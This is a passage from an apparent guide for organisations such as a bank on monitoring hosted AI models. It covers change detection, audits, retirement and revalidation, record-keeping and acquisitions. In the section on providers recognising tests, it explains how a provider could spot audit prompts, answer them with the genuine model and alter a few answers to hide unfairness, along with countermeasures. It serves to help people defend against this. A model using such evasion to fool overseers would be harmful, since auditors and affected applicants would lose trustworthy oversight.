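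An alarm also doesn't prove that a service is worse, because legitimate differences in server software can change the answers produced from the same weights. For AI agents, *AgentProv* (2026) applies the MMD to the tools a model chooses in predefined situations.

### Token probabilities and near-ties

Token probabilities reveal small changes much more cheaply. The 2025 method by Chauvin and colleagues sends the single letter "x", requests one token in reply and records the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between requests even when the model has not changed, so the method averages them over several requests before comparing two sets. It then checks whether the difference is larger than would be expected if the same requests were split at random.

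Chauvin and colleagues tested whether token probabilities could reveal changes in 290 slightly altered models. The method achieved an AUROC of 0.92 (0.5 is chance), compared with 0.88 for a set of 100 algebra questions and 0.67 for model equality testing. At GPT-4.1 prices, a year of hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 with token probabilities, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with model equality testing.

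They also monitored 189 commercial services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They found none in 19 OpenAI services. When they asked some of the hosts about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Without confirmation, it is unclear how many of the 37 were false alarms.

The method's main weakness is that few services return token probabilities. Only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through the gateway OpenRouter returned them. The method can also miss a change that affects only later parts of an answer, and it can't show whether a new model or new server software caused a change.

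Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a way to detect changes using only the text of a model's answers. They look for prompts where two words are almost equally likely to come first in the answer. If the only candidates are words A and B, the chance that the model picks A is 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)/T)), where a and b are the model's internal scores for the two words and T is the temperature. With T at 0.01, if the scores start equal and a then rises by 0.05 relative to b, the chance of A rises from 50% to over 99%.

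A tester can check for unannounced changes using prompts for which the model is about equally likely to begin its answer with either of two words. To find them, the tester sends many short prompts repeatedly at temperature zero and keeps those whose first word varies. The tester collects 50 reference answers for each of five such prompts, then checks for changes by sending each prompt three times. If the model has not changed, each prompt gives the same first word all three times in about a quarter of checks, but all five do so together only about once in 1,000 checks. Seeing all five do so is therefore evidence that the model has changed.

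This method scored 0.90 at $2.20 a year for hourly monitoring, while model equality testing scored 0.61 at about the same cost. Over 23 days, the first method found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services. One of these changes matched Together AI's redirect of the Mistral model on 29 January 2026.

The detection figures in the table come from different experiments, so they are only roughly comparable.

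| Method | Cost | Detection | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | About 585 answers on each side, or 1,100 for daily tests | 80% for a rise from 2% to 5% | Anything the prompts or scoring don't cover |
| Model equality testing | About 250 answers on each side; under $1 per audit | Median of 77.4% | Mild compression; changes to a minority of requests |
| Token probabilities | $0.14 a year, tested hourly | AUROC of 0.92 | Services that withhold probabilities; changes after the first token |
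| Near-ties | $2.20 a year, tested hourly | AUROC of 0.90 | Hidden reasoning; no control over temperature |

The two cheapest methods are of little use on GPT-6 Astra and other closed models whose providers withhold token probabilities, the temperature setting and the raw reasoning. Customers of these models must rely on fixed prompts and comparisons of whole answers, which cost more and miss more changes.

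### Checking whether a service runs the model it advertises

The tests above compare a service with its own past, so they won't reveal a host that has run the wrong model from the start. An auditor needs answers from the genuine model to detect that. Anyone with enough computing power can get these answers for an open-weight model by running a copy, but the only reference for a closed model is usually the provider's own API.

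Cai and colleagues tried several quick ways to detect a change, and most failed. Software trained to recognise a model's writing style distinguished compressed models from the originals with close to 50% accuracy, about the same as guessing. When asked to identify itself, a model revealed its family at best, and a host could change the reply with a system instruction. Exact matching also failed, because hosted services and local copies of the same models never gave exactly the same answers across 100 questions, even with randomness turned off. Token probabilities were the strongest evidence, but a host can withhold them.

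Another 2025 method, by Zhu and colleagues, also requires a copy of the model's weights. For each prompt, it compares one answer from the service with about 100 from a local copy of the model, ranking the service's answer among the local ones by the probability the local copy assigns to each. *DiFR* (2025) explains that these ranks should be evenly spread over many prompts if the two models are the same.

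Substitution is a particular risk with "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 of them in 187 research papers. Most had no verifiable identity or did not disclose where their models came from. According to the study, a service that passes a check may not stay consistent afterwards, so an overseer who has to use a reseller needs to keep testing it.

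If hosts ran their live services inside secure enclaves, the sealed parts of a computer described earlier, the hardware could certify which model was running. In a test by Cai and colleagues with 64 simultaneous requests, an enclave slowed a small model by only about 3%. But the host has to agree to use an enclave, and the auditor has to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

### When the provider recognises the test

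A dishonest provider could identify test prompts, answer them with the genuine model and use a cheaper one for all other prompts. Cai and colleagues describe this as a possible attack but did not catch a host using it. Fixed prompts, such as a single "x" sent every hour, are especially easy to recognise.

Companies in other fields have given regulators' queries special treatment. In 2025, Reuters reported that Meta had tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements. Meta then ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements they turned up, which made its platform look cleaner than it was.

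The bank can make its tests harder to recognise by basing them on real applications with the personal details changed, and by sending them at irregular times through the same account and software as live requests. It can also save reference answers for a large set of applications when it approves the model, then test with a different part of the set each time.

A regulator usually can't hide in this way, because the provider knows an audit is under way. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, show how easy it then is to cheat. If an auditor tests 200 people from each of two groups, a provider can hide one percentage point of unfairness by changing just two answers (0.01 × 200). Their protocol, published in August 2026, makes cheating harder by hiding which answers the auditor looks at:

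1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of test cases.
2. The provider records its model's answers to all of them and commits to these with a cryptographic fingerprint, so that it can't change them later.
3. The auditor looks up the answers to a random sample, using a cryptographic method (private information retrieval) that prevents the provider from learning which ones.

The auditor also includes a few cases whose true answers it already knows, perhaps because it sent them earlier as an ordinary customer. If any of the provider's answers differ from the known ones, the auditor has caught the provider cheating.

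Godinot and colleagues simulated a provider that tried to hide half of its unfairness. They first used a dataset about criminal defendants, with race as the protected characteristic. With 50 known cases, the chance of catching the provider rose from 68% in an ordinary audit to 90%. With five, it rose only from 11% to 21%. In a hate-speech dataset where the smallest group made up 8% of cases, it rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%, even with 50 known cases.

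These gains depend on how cautious the provider is. The simulated provider couldn't see the sample, so to be safer it removed the whole gap between groups instead of half, which meant changing about twice the share of answers. A provider willing to risk failing the audit could change fewer answers and would be harder to catch.

Lookups take between about a millisecond and four seconds, depending on how much data the provider stores. However, the provider has to cooperate, which a regulator might be able to require but a bank could not. The provider also knows the full set of cases and can falsify answers throughout it. Godinot and colleagues tested the protocol on yes-or-no classifiers, so its value for auditing language models is unproven.

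### What to do after an alarm

The bank should agree on the steps before the first alarm, including who can restrict the system:

1. Repeat the test the same day with new answers. A chance result will usually disappear.
2. Check the bank's own instructions, settings and software for recent changes.
3. Read the provider's changelog and status page, and the host's list of redirects. If possible, send the same prompts to the same model through another host. Anthropic's fault with stray Thai and Chinese characters, for example, did not affect other companies' platforms.
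4. Rerun the tests that justified using the model, such as the comparison of men and women with the same finances. A change that triggers an alarm may have no effect on lending.
5. If the effect is serious or still unknown, have loan officers decide the affected cases, or return to an earlier version if the provider still serves one.
6. Send the provider the prompts, answers and exact times. Anthropic credits users who sent specific, reproducible examples with helping it find the 2026 faults.
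7. Record the dates of the last clean test and the first alarm, and keep all logs from between them. The bank may have to review the decisions it made in that period.

The bank should not collect a new reference set until the model has passed the tests in step 4. Otherwise, the bank would compare all later answers with those of a service that nobody had approved.

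## Retesting when a model is retired, and keeping evidence of past decisions

A retirement is easier to notice than an unannounced change, because the provider usually publishes the date. But the bank loses the model it tested and approved. It then has to revalidate, which means repeating the old model's approval tests on its replacement. The bank also has to answer for the old model's past recommendations, even though it can no longer run that model.

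### How long models last

*Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (Ku and Siddiqui, 2026) covers 22 model retirements at three providers. The median time from release to retirement was 16.45 months, and 17 of the 22 models lasted less than two years. The shortest life was 3.9 months and the longest 40.3. These retirements are only a sample, and two of the dates are planned ones for Gemini 2.5 models that Google's API served for several weeks longer.

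Some recent models have lasted much less time than any in the census. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026. Eight weeks later, on 8 October, it began redirecting requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and announced the change in its release notes the same day. Gemini 4 Argon came out on 13 October, and Google will redirect requests for it to another model on 15 December, after 14 days' notice, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements.

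| Service | Notice for recent retirements | What happens to later requests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Six months for GPT-5 and o3; three for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | They fail, unless the customer has arranged dedicated capacity |
| Anthropic's API | 60 to 62 days for every date announced since December 2025 | They fail |
| Google's Gemini API | 29 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash; 14 days for Gemini 4 Argon | A different model answers them |
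| Google Cloud | Varies by model; new customers lose access a month earlier | They usually return an error |

Anthropic used to give some models longer. Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3, whose retirements it announced in 2025, both got about six months.

A failed request interrupts the bank's loan screening, but somebody notices within minutes, whereas a redirected request returns an ordinary answer from a model the bank may never have tested. In December 2025, Google's *Gemini deprecations* still described a shutdown as turning a model off completely. On 18 September 2026, Google told customers that it would serve the Gemini 2.5 models "until further notice". It gave that notice on 2 November, and since 1 December it has redirected requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Redirection is convenient for a customer who missed the email and runs a low-stakes service such as a recipe app, but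 the bank would be better off with an error. It can produce one itself by programming its software to stop calling a model on the retirement date.

Retirement dates also differ between hosts. Anthropic retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet on its own API on 19 February 2026, but the data company Databricks kept it until 12 April, according to Databricks' *Generative AI models maintenance policy*. On 16 November, Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still listed Gemini 3.7 Flash as a supported model on Google Cloud, more than five weeks after Google's other service had stopped using it. Even one company's pages can be inconsistent. A customer reported in a post on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, that one page gave no shutdown date for the model and another gave 20 October 2026.

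That customer had a second problem, because its workload ran in batches on a fine-tuned model and Google's documentation said the batch service did not support fine-tuned versions of newer models. Customers who have fine-tuned a model should check this early. OpenAI retires fine-tuned models on the same day as their base models, and its self-serve customers will soon be unable to train new ones.

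A provider can remove a model from a product long before removing it from the API. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT 15 days later, while API customers will keep access until January 2027. An organisation whose staff use both needs to record a separate retirement date for each.

Providers give customers some help tracking retirements. OpenAI's API lists a shutdown date for models that have one, so software can check it every day. Anthropic lets customers export their usage by model and API key, which can reveal a forgotten system that still calls an old version. It also publishes a tentative earliest retirement date for each active model. In mid-November, the furthest away of these dates was in November 2027.

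The recommended replacement can change during the notice period. GPT-5 was due to shut down on 11 December 2026. In the summer, OpenAI advised customers to move to GPT-5.6 Sol, but by mid-November it was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol instead. A bank that had started early and tested the first recommendation had to decide whether to switch to a model that would be retired sooner or test GPT-6.1 Sol as well.

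### Nineteen changed decisions out of fifty

Groq, a company that hosts open-weight models, stopped serving Llama 3.3 70B to most customers on 16 August 2026. In its deprecation notice, Groq recommended GPT-OSS 120B or a Qwen model as the replacement and promised "exceptional performance with faster inference".

Siddiqui had already given both Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 120B the same 50 cases, each of which they had to approve or decline. Ku then compared their answers case by case:

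| | GPT-OSS 120B approves | GPT-OSS 120B declines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B approves | 5 | 18 | 23 |
| Llama 3.3 70B declines | 1 | 26 | 27 |
| Total | 6 | 44 | 50 |

The replacement reversed 19 decisions, or 38%, with a 95% confidence interval from 25.9% to 51.8%. Approvals fell from 23 to 6.

A paired test shows whether chance could explain the fall. It ignores the 31 cases where the models agreed and looks only at the 19 they disagreed on. If the replacement had no tendency to be stricter or more lenient, each of these cases would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. Nineteen tosses can come out in 2¹⁹ = 524,288 ways. Only one of these has all 19 changes towards refusal, and 19 have 18 changes towards refusal and one towards approval. Counting equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles the total:

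p = 2 × (1 + 19) / 524,288 ≈ 0.00008

Chance would therefore produce a split this uneven about once in 13,000 tries. Ordinary variation between runs doesn't explain it either. Siddiqui ran each case three times on each model at temperature zero. For each family's two models, the decision varied between runs in only 2 of 100 combinations of model and case.

The paired test detects a shift towards refusal or approval, but it can miss other changes. If ten decisions had changed towards refusal and nine towards approval, p would be 1, even though the same number of applicants would have received a different answer. A bank needs to count the reversals as well as check their direction.

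These results have several weaknesses. Ku chose the comparison after the answers existed. The Llama models could write at most 120 tokens and had no reasoning setting, while the GPT-OSS models could write up to 900 and reasoned at low effort, so these differences may explain some of the reversals. Fifty cases is a small sample, and these open-weight models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The comparison also doesn't show which model was right. Perhaps Llama approved too many cases and the replacement was an improvement.

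Groq's other recommended move, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-OSS 20B, reversed 32 of the 50 decisions. This result is less meaningful than it looks, because the old model had approved 49 of the cases. That makes it a poor baseline, since almost any stricter model would reverse many of its decisions.

A bank therefore can't use the 38% figure to predict what will happen when it moves from one Claude or GPT model to the next. But the figure shows that a host's recommendation is no evidence that two models will decide alike, so the bank has to compare the models on its own cases.

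### A procedure for revalidation

OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both models and compare outputs, speed and cost before they switch. For loan screening, the bank needs a more formal version:

1. **Freeze a set of cases.** It should contain real applications with the personal details changed, past mistakes, borderline cases, and the matched applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. The bank should put part of the set aside and not use it to adjust the system instructions.
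2. **Set the acceptance limits.** The bank does this before anyone sees the new model's answers. It might allow the approval rate to move by at most three percentage points and require that the gap between men and women does not grow by more than one.
3. **Run both models side by side.** They should get the same cases through the same software, well before the retirement date. The bank should also repeat some cases to learn how much each model varies on its own.
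4. **Adjust the instructions if necessary.** A new model may interpret the old wording differently. The bank then runs the final version on the cases it put aside.
5. **Review the reversals by hand.** Loan officers judge each one without knowing which model gave which answer. They should also check a sample of cases where the models agreed, because both can be wrong.
6. **Approve or reject the replacement.** A named person signs the decision and can limit the approval, for instance to small loans.
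7. **Save the results.** The bank also collects new reference answers for its daily monitoring.

Running both models on the same cases greatly reduces the number of cases the bank needs. Suppose the replacement would change 10% of decisions, 7% towards refusal and 3% towards approval, so that the refusal rate rises from 30% to 34%. For an 80% chance of detecting this rise, the bank needs approximately

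n = (1.96√p + 0.84√(p − d²))² / d²

cases, where p is the share of decisions that change (0.10) and d is the net change (0.04). This comes to about 490. If the bank compared the old model's results on one group of applicants with the new model's results on another, it would need about 2,100 in each group. The difference arises because applicants vary a good deal more than the two models do.

The bank should also interpret the result against the limits in step 2. Suppose that 500 cases produce 30 changes towards refusal and 20 towards approval. A paired test would find no significant difference, but that would not show that the replacement is acceptable. The net change towards refusal is two percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −0.8 to 4.8, so the true change could easily exceed the bank's limit of three. At the same rates, the bank would need about 4,000 cases to bring the whole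 interval within the limit.

Ku and Siddiqui recommend calling such a result inconclusive, because it isn't evidence that the models behave alike. They also reject a fixed number of repeat runs. A model that gives the same decision 30 times in a row could still deviate up to 11% of the time. About 157 identical runs would bring that upper limit below 2.4%, provided the runs are independent, which hosted models don't guarantee.

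A bank can complete this work in Anthropic's 60 days if it already has the case set and its loan officers have time for the reviews. It could hardly do so in the 14 days Google gave for Gemini 4 Argon. The bank should start testing when a plausible successor comes out, without waiting for the retirement notice. Some of this work will go to models it never adopts, but it can reuse the case set and limits.

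A provider will seldom postpone a model's retirement because a customer's tests went badly. Google did postpone one image model's retirement from October 2026 to March 2027, according to its release notes for September, but a bank can't plan on that. If the replacement fails the bank's tests, loan officers take over the screening until another model passes.

### When the old model has already gone

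A bank that missed the retirement date may still be able to use the model. Another host may have set a later date, as Databricks did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown, and Groq let enterprise customers with committed-spend contracts keep using Llama 3.3 70B after ending access for others. If the model is open-weight, the bank can run it on its own machines. None of these options fully restores the old system, because a different host or a local copy can give different answers from the same weights.

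Without the old model, the bank can use its own records. If it saved each application exactly as the model received it, it can send the same text to the replacement and compare the new answers with the saved ones. This keeps the benefits of a paired comparison, but the bank can no longer repeat a case on the old model or see how it would have treated a slightly different application. Past applications that the bank used to adjust the new instructions also make poor test cases.

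A bank with neither the retired model nor the records has to approve the replacement from scratch, by comparing the replacement's recommendations with those of experienced loan officers and later with actual repayments. It can't tell how the change affected applicants. Some developers look for other people's records. In October 2026, one posted on OpenAI's developer forum asking for archived outputs from a version of GPT-3.5.

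### What the AI Act requires companies to keep

The AI Act sets long retention periods for some records of high-risk systems, but Ku and Siddiqui explain that these don't cover the model itself. Article 18 requires the system maker to keep certain documents available to authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market, including the technical documentation, the quality-management documentation and the EU declaration of conformity. Under Article 19, the maker must keep automatically generated logs that it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months unless another law sets a different period.

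Neither article requires anyone to keep the model running or preserve its weights. Ten years is about seven times the median model lifespan in the census, so most of the documents will describe systems that nobody can query.

Suppose a woman complains, eight months after a bank refused her application, that it would have accepted a man with the same finances. If keeping logs for six months suited the system's purpose, the maker may lawfully have deleted them two months earlier. The technical documentation still exists and may describe how the maker tested the system for bias, but general test results don't show how the model would have treated her application with one detail changed. If the provider has retired the model, the bank can answer her only with evidence it saved beforehand.

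### Three kinds of evidence

The bank may need to show what the system decided, what the decision was based on, or what the model would have done with a different application. Good evidence for one of these can be useless for another. The table is based mainly on the claims that Ku and Siddiqui distinguish and the preservation package they propose.

| What the bank wants to show | What to save | What this leaves unproven |
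|---|---|---|
| What the system decided | The answer, date and time, model version, host, the final decision and the name of the person who took it, with a cryptographic fingerprint of the record | Whether the information behind the decision was true |
| What the decision was based on | The full application as sent, system instructions, lending policy, retrieved documents, settings, tools, filter results and the loan officer's notes | How the model would have answered anything else |
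| What the model would have done otherwise | Paired tests from before the retirement, with the rules set in advance, repeat runs and every raw answer; or a copy of the model that someone can still run | Any question that nobody tested, unless a copy survives |

A cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file, can reveal later changes to a record but not whether the record was true to begin with. If the bank's staff keep both the record and the fingerprint, they could replace both. An outside party can prevent this by signing and dating the fingerprint when the bank creates the record. Ku and Siddiqui would not let a bank call its evidence independently verified if the bank controls the verifier, even if the verifier is legally a separate company.

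The host belongs in the record because the same Claude model can have different filters on Bedrock and on Anthropic's API.

Deployers tend to save the model's written explanation as evidence of why it refused an application, but Siddiqui's repeat runs give reason for caution. In 38 of 100 combinations of model and case, the two Llama models made the same decision in all three runs but worded the reason differently. For the two GPT-OSS models, this happened in 22. Some of these changes may be harmless rephrasing, since the comparison counted any difference in the text. Still, the bank should file the explanation as something the model wrote, and rely on the application and the instructions to establish why the decision was made.

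The third kind of evidence takes the most planning because the bank can create it only while it has the model. After each refusal, its software could resend the application with the applicant's sex changed and save both answers. A bank that refuses 3,000 applications a year would pay for 3,000 more requests, plus some repeats where the two answers differ. The bank could run the same test for age or nationality. When the woman complains eight months later, the bank can show her what the model recommended for a man with the same finances, even if the model no longer exists.

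The bank can't prepare for every question this way. An applicant might argue that the model misread an unusual employment contract, a case nobody thought to test. A retirement notice is the last good opportunity to deal with such cases, so the bank should go through its open complaints, run the tests each might need, and record which questions it left untested. After the retirement date, it should say that it can no longer answer those questions. It should never present the replacement model's result as what the old model would have done.

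All this means storing a lot of sensitive information. Full applications contain salaries, debts and sometimes illnesses, so a thief would find them much more useful than a table of fingerprints. The bank should set a retention period that covers the time applicants have to complain, then delete the applications unless a case is still open.

### Preserved weights and escrow

If someone keeps a working copy of a retired model, an investigator can ask it new questions years later. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights, which keeps this possible. Once a model's weights are gone, nobody can rebuild it from its documentation.

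But the commitment doesn't give anyone outside the company access, and Anthropic has set no date for making past models available again. The weights alone also wouldn't be enough to reproduce an answer from November 2026. Anthropic would need that month's filters, routing and sampling software, and the bank would have to supply its own instructions.

Under an escrow arrangement, an independent custodian would hold a copy of the model and run it, or release it, under conditions agreed in advance. Siddiqui argued for this in an earlier paper, *The Retiring Witness* (2026). Of these measures, only escrow could make it possible to answer an unforeseen question about a closed model without the provider's help at the time. It would also prevent a provider that may be a party to the dispute from controlling the evidence, and the copy could survive if the provider closed. The custodian could keep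 the weights private by running the agreed questions and returning only the answers.

The main objections to escrow are security and cost. A leading model's weights are very valuable to thieves, so a custodian holding copies from several providers would be an obvious target. Some models could also help an attacker if their safety filters were missing. The custodian would have to keep the old software working on suitable hardware for years, perhaps to answer only a handful of questions. Providers would probably pass the cost on to customers who never need the service. Ku and Siddiqui don't estimate how often a dispute would depend on rerunning a retired model, so it is hard to judge whether the benefit justifies the expense.

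They also propose that a record describing a model as "in escrow" should identify the arrangement and its limits. Otherwise a bank might discover during a dispute that the custodian has the weights but not the software, or can release the weights only if the provider goes bankrupt.

A cheaper arrangement would leave the weights with the provider and give an outside custodian only their fingerprint, taken when the model is released. In a dispute, the provider would run the agreed questions on the preserved model while an independent expert checked that the weights matched the fingerprint. This avoids creating a second copy that could be stolen, but it depends on the provider surviving and cooperating. For loan screening, where the common complaints are predictable, paired tests at the time of the decision are probably enough. Full escrow is easier to justify where people may contest a decision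 many years later on grounds nobody foresaw, as can happen in criminal cases.

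## Handling a change of ownership

A sale seldom comes with a timetable for customers, unlike a model's retirement. An acquisition can disrupt oversight in three ways. A model provider may cut off a product because it objects to the product's new owner. A new owner may take control of a provider, along with its promises and its customers' data. Or another company may buy, and perhaps close, the tool that an organisation uses to test and monitor its models.

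### How Cursor nearly lost OpenAI's models

Cursor is a coding tool that lets programmers choose among models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Cursor itself. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought Cursor in 2026. SpaceX had combined with xAI, the developer of Grok, in February, so it competed with Cursor's main suppliers. According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX and Cursor tentatively agreed to merge in late April and confirmed a $60 billion deal in June. The sale closed on 14 August.

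Two weeks later, on 28 August, OpenAI notified SpaceX that it intended to end its contract to supply Cursor. The contract gave OpenAI a limited period to cancel after a change of control. OpenAI proposed to stop supplying its models on 12 November, 76 days later, and said this was the longest notice the contract provided. In the meantime, Cursor would get no new OpenAI models, including Astra, which was about to come out.

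OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms. It said that Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms through distillation (training one model on another's answers). According to the research firm IDC (2026), ownership mattered because SpaceX now controlled both Cursor, which received answers from OpenAI's models, and Grok, which SpaceX could train on those answers. IDC adds that nobody had accused Cursor itself of misuse. OpenAI was not a neutral judge of the risk, since it and Musk had spent much of the year in court against each other.

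Shah and Kalia reported in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* that Musk replied, "I couldn't care less". Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder and by then a SpaceX executive, was more conciliatory, saying that OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor's user traffic and that the companies were talking. Within hours of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic, which has a partnership with SpaceX, said it planned to add computing capacity for Claude in Cursor.

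The cutoff never happened. OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026). The tool, which SpaceX had renamed Grok Build that week, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI says the agreement strengthens protections around the use of its models and their outputs, but has described these protections only in general terms. Customers should ask whether the protections involve more logging of their prompts.

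Even without a cutoff, the ban on new models would eventually have left Cursor with no OpenAI models, as OpenAI retired the older ones. For example, the recommended replacement for GPT-5 came out after the ban began.

### What a customer's own API key could replace

If OpenAI had gone ahead and cut Cursor off, programmers could still have used its models there by entering their own API key and paying OpenAI's standard prices. The key works when the programmer selects an OpenAI model by hand. It does not work for cloud agents, Automations, the command-line tool or automatic model selection, according to *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026).

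Cursor's *Why is BYOK not available on cloud agents* explains why programmers cannot use their own keys with cloud agents ("BYOK" stands for "bring your own key"). The editor on the programmer's computer attaches the key to each request, and Cursor does not store it. A cloud agent may keep working for hours after the programmer disconnects, when the editor can no longer supply the key.

Popular AI's list of features that the key doesn't cover also includes Tab, which suggests code as the programmer types. Tab would probably have kept working after the cutoff, because it runs on Cursor's own models, according to Cursor's *Please describe how OpenAI keys is working*. The main loss would have been OpenAI's models in unattended work, where a sudden change of model is also riskiest. No programmer is watching to reject a bad answer, so the agent relies on tests and limits that somebody chose with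 a particular model in mind.

A customer that switched to its own key would also have needed to review a second contract. OpenAI's terms, including the retention period and request limits, would have applied directly to the customer, even if it had previously dealt only with Cursor.

### Windsurf's five days

Windsurf, another coding tool, had much less warning in 2025. That spring, news outlets reported that OpenAI was about to buy it for roughly $3 billion. Anthropic launched Claude 4 in May without giving Windsurf direct access. In early June, it also withdrew nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for older Claude models, with less than five days' notice, according to Varun Mohan, then Windsurf's chief executive.

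Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be odd for the company to sell Claude to OpenAI, and also mentioned a shortage of computing power. Windsurf found some Claude capacity at other hosts, but it had to remove Claude from its free plan. Customers who wanted Claude 4 could enter their own Anthropic keys. OpenAI's planned purchase of Windsurf fell through in July. Another AI company, Cognition, bought Windsurf and announced that Claude was fully available again.

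When SpaceX obtained its option to buy Cursor, an InfoWorld article summarised on daily.dev warned that OpenAI and Anthropic might both restrict Cursor's access to their models, as had happened with Windsurf. Only OpenAI tried to do so. Anthropic had cut off Windsurf when OpenAI, its main competitor, was expected to buy it, but a year later it offered Cursor more capacity after SpaceX, a partner, had bought the company. To estimate the risk from a deal, a customer should therefore consider the relationship between the buyer and each provider whose models the product uses. A provider's general statements about serving developers are a poor guide.

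In both cases the provider withheld its newest model before it cut off, or tried to cut off, access to the older ones. If a product doesn't get a new model on the same day as its competitors, it may soon lose access to the provider's older models too.

European law offers little protection here. Constantin pointed out in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) that the EU's switching rules protect customers who choose to leave a provider, but not those whose provider cuts them off. The recruitment agency would be in an even weaker position. If a rival of the model provider bought the company that makes the agency's software, the agency might first learn of a cutoff from the news.

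### When a provider comes under new control

The sale of a provider does not change its models' weights, so the models give the same answers the day after as the day before. The new owner can later change retirement dates, filters, how customers' data is used and which staff investigate faults. Daily tests may detect a new filter, but not a change in who can read the logs.

xAI's combination with SpaceX is a mild example, since Musk already controlled both. The Cursor sale is more informative, because Cursor develops models too and had data from a large number of customers.

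Some of that data reached the buyer's model before the sale closed. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) had been training a model jointly with Cursor since the spring. It released Grok 4.5 in July, and the model card discloses extra training on anonymised data about how people worked in Cursor. Cursor also rewrote its page on data use that month. According to an automated summary by ConductAtlas, the new text added SpaceXAI to a list of providers but replaced the names of three hosts with a general description. Customers therefore had less information about which companies could see their code.

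In June, the commentator Penn advised non-enterprise customers with private data to leave Cursor and request deletion before the sale closed (*Warning*, 2026). Penn, who is not a lawyer, had compared the two companies' terms and found Cursor's privacy protections significantly stronger than xAI's. The advice was sensible for data Cursor still held, but deletion could not undo any training already done on that data. Customers required to keep records would also have needed to export them before requesting deletion.

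The buyer's record gave customers another reason to be careful. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) describes a security researcher's finding that SpaceXAI's coding tool uploaded much more of customers' code than its tasks required. Soon after the researcher published this, the uploads appeared to stop without users updating the tool. SpaceXAI said it never retained code from customers with zero-retention agreements, and promised to delete everything that other users had uploaded. Axios noted that developers whose code contained passwords or keys might still have to replace them.

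That tool was called Grok Build, the name SpaceX has since given to Cursor. An entry for "Grok Build" in an organisation's list of AI systems could therefore refer to either product, depending on when someone wrote it. According to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*, Cursor kept its name when the sale closed in August, and its announcement included no leadership changes and no product commitments beyond the new Grok 4.6. Customers could easily have concluded that little would change, but SpaceX renamed Cursor less than four months later.

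### When someone buys the testing tool

Overseers also depend on smaller companies whose software runs tests, records answers or attacks an application to find its weaknesses. Several of these companies changed owners in 2025 and 2026, with very different results for their customers.

| Tool | Main use | New owner | Service afterwards | Customers' data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights & Biases | Tracking model training; testing and logging applications | CoreWeave, a cloud company (2025) | Continued | Stayed on the service, under a new owner |
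| Humanloop | Managing prompts, tests and logs | None; Anthropic hired the founders and much of the team (2025) | Closed on 8 September 2025 | Customers had to export it before the closure |
| Neptune | Tracking model training | OpenAI (agreed December 2025) | Closed to outside customers in March 2026 | Customers had about three months to export it |
| Promptfoo | Testing and attacking applications | OpenAI (announced March 2026) | Continued, with an open-source version | Users can keep it on their own machines |

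Humanloop's customers had the least time. They learned in July 2025 that the service would close, and had until early September to move their prompts, test cases and logs. A bank that kept its approval tests only on Humanloop could have lost the evidence it used to approve a model that was still running well.

The buyer's purpose is a useful clue to whether a service will continue after a sale. OpenAI already used Neptune to follow its own training runs and wanted the tool for internal work, while Anthropic wanted Humanloop's staff, so neither had much reason to keep serving outside customers. CoreWeave had good reason to keep Weights & Biases open because it planned to sell the service alongside its computing power.

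Security firms have also been buying companies that make testing tools. Palo Alto Networks completed its purchase of Protect AI in July 2025, and Check Point agreed to buy Lakera that September. Neither buyer sells a leading language model, so neither gains when one provider's model does better than another's. But both sell products that block attacks, and tests that find many weaknesses help sell those products. Customers therefore have more reason to suspect these tools of exaggerating weaknesses than of missing them.

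### Whether a provider should own the tool that tests its rivals

The question of independence is hardest for Promptfoo. OpenAI recommends it to former users of its Evals dashboard, but customers also use it to compare OpenAI's models with competitors' models.

The owner of a testing tool can favour its own models without falsifying anything. It chooses which attacks run by default, how soon the tool supports a rival's new model, and which model grades the answers. The choice of grader matters because Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in 2024 that language models tend to score their own writing above other text that people consider equally good. If customers store their results on the owner's servers, the owner may also learn where rival models fail and which questions customers will use to test its own models.

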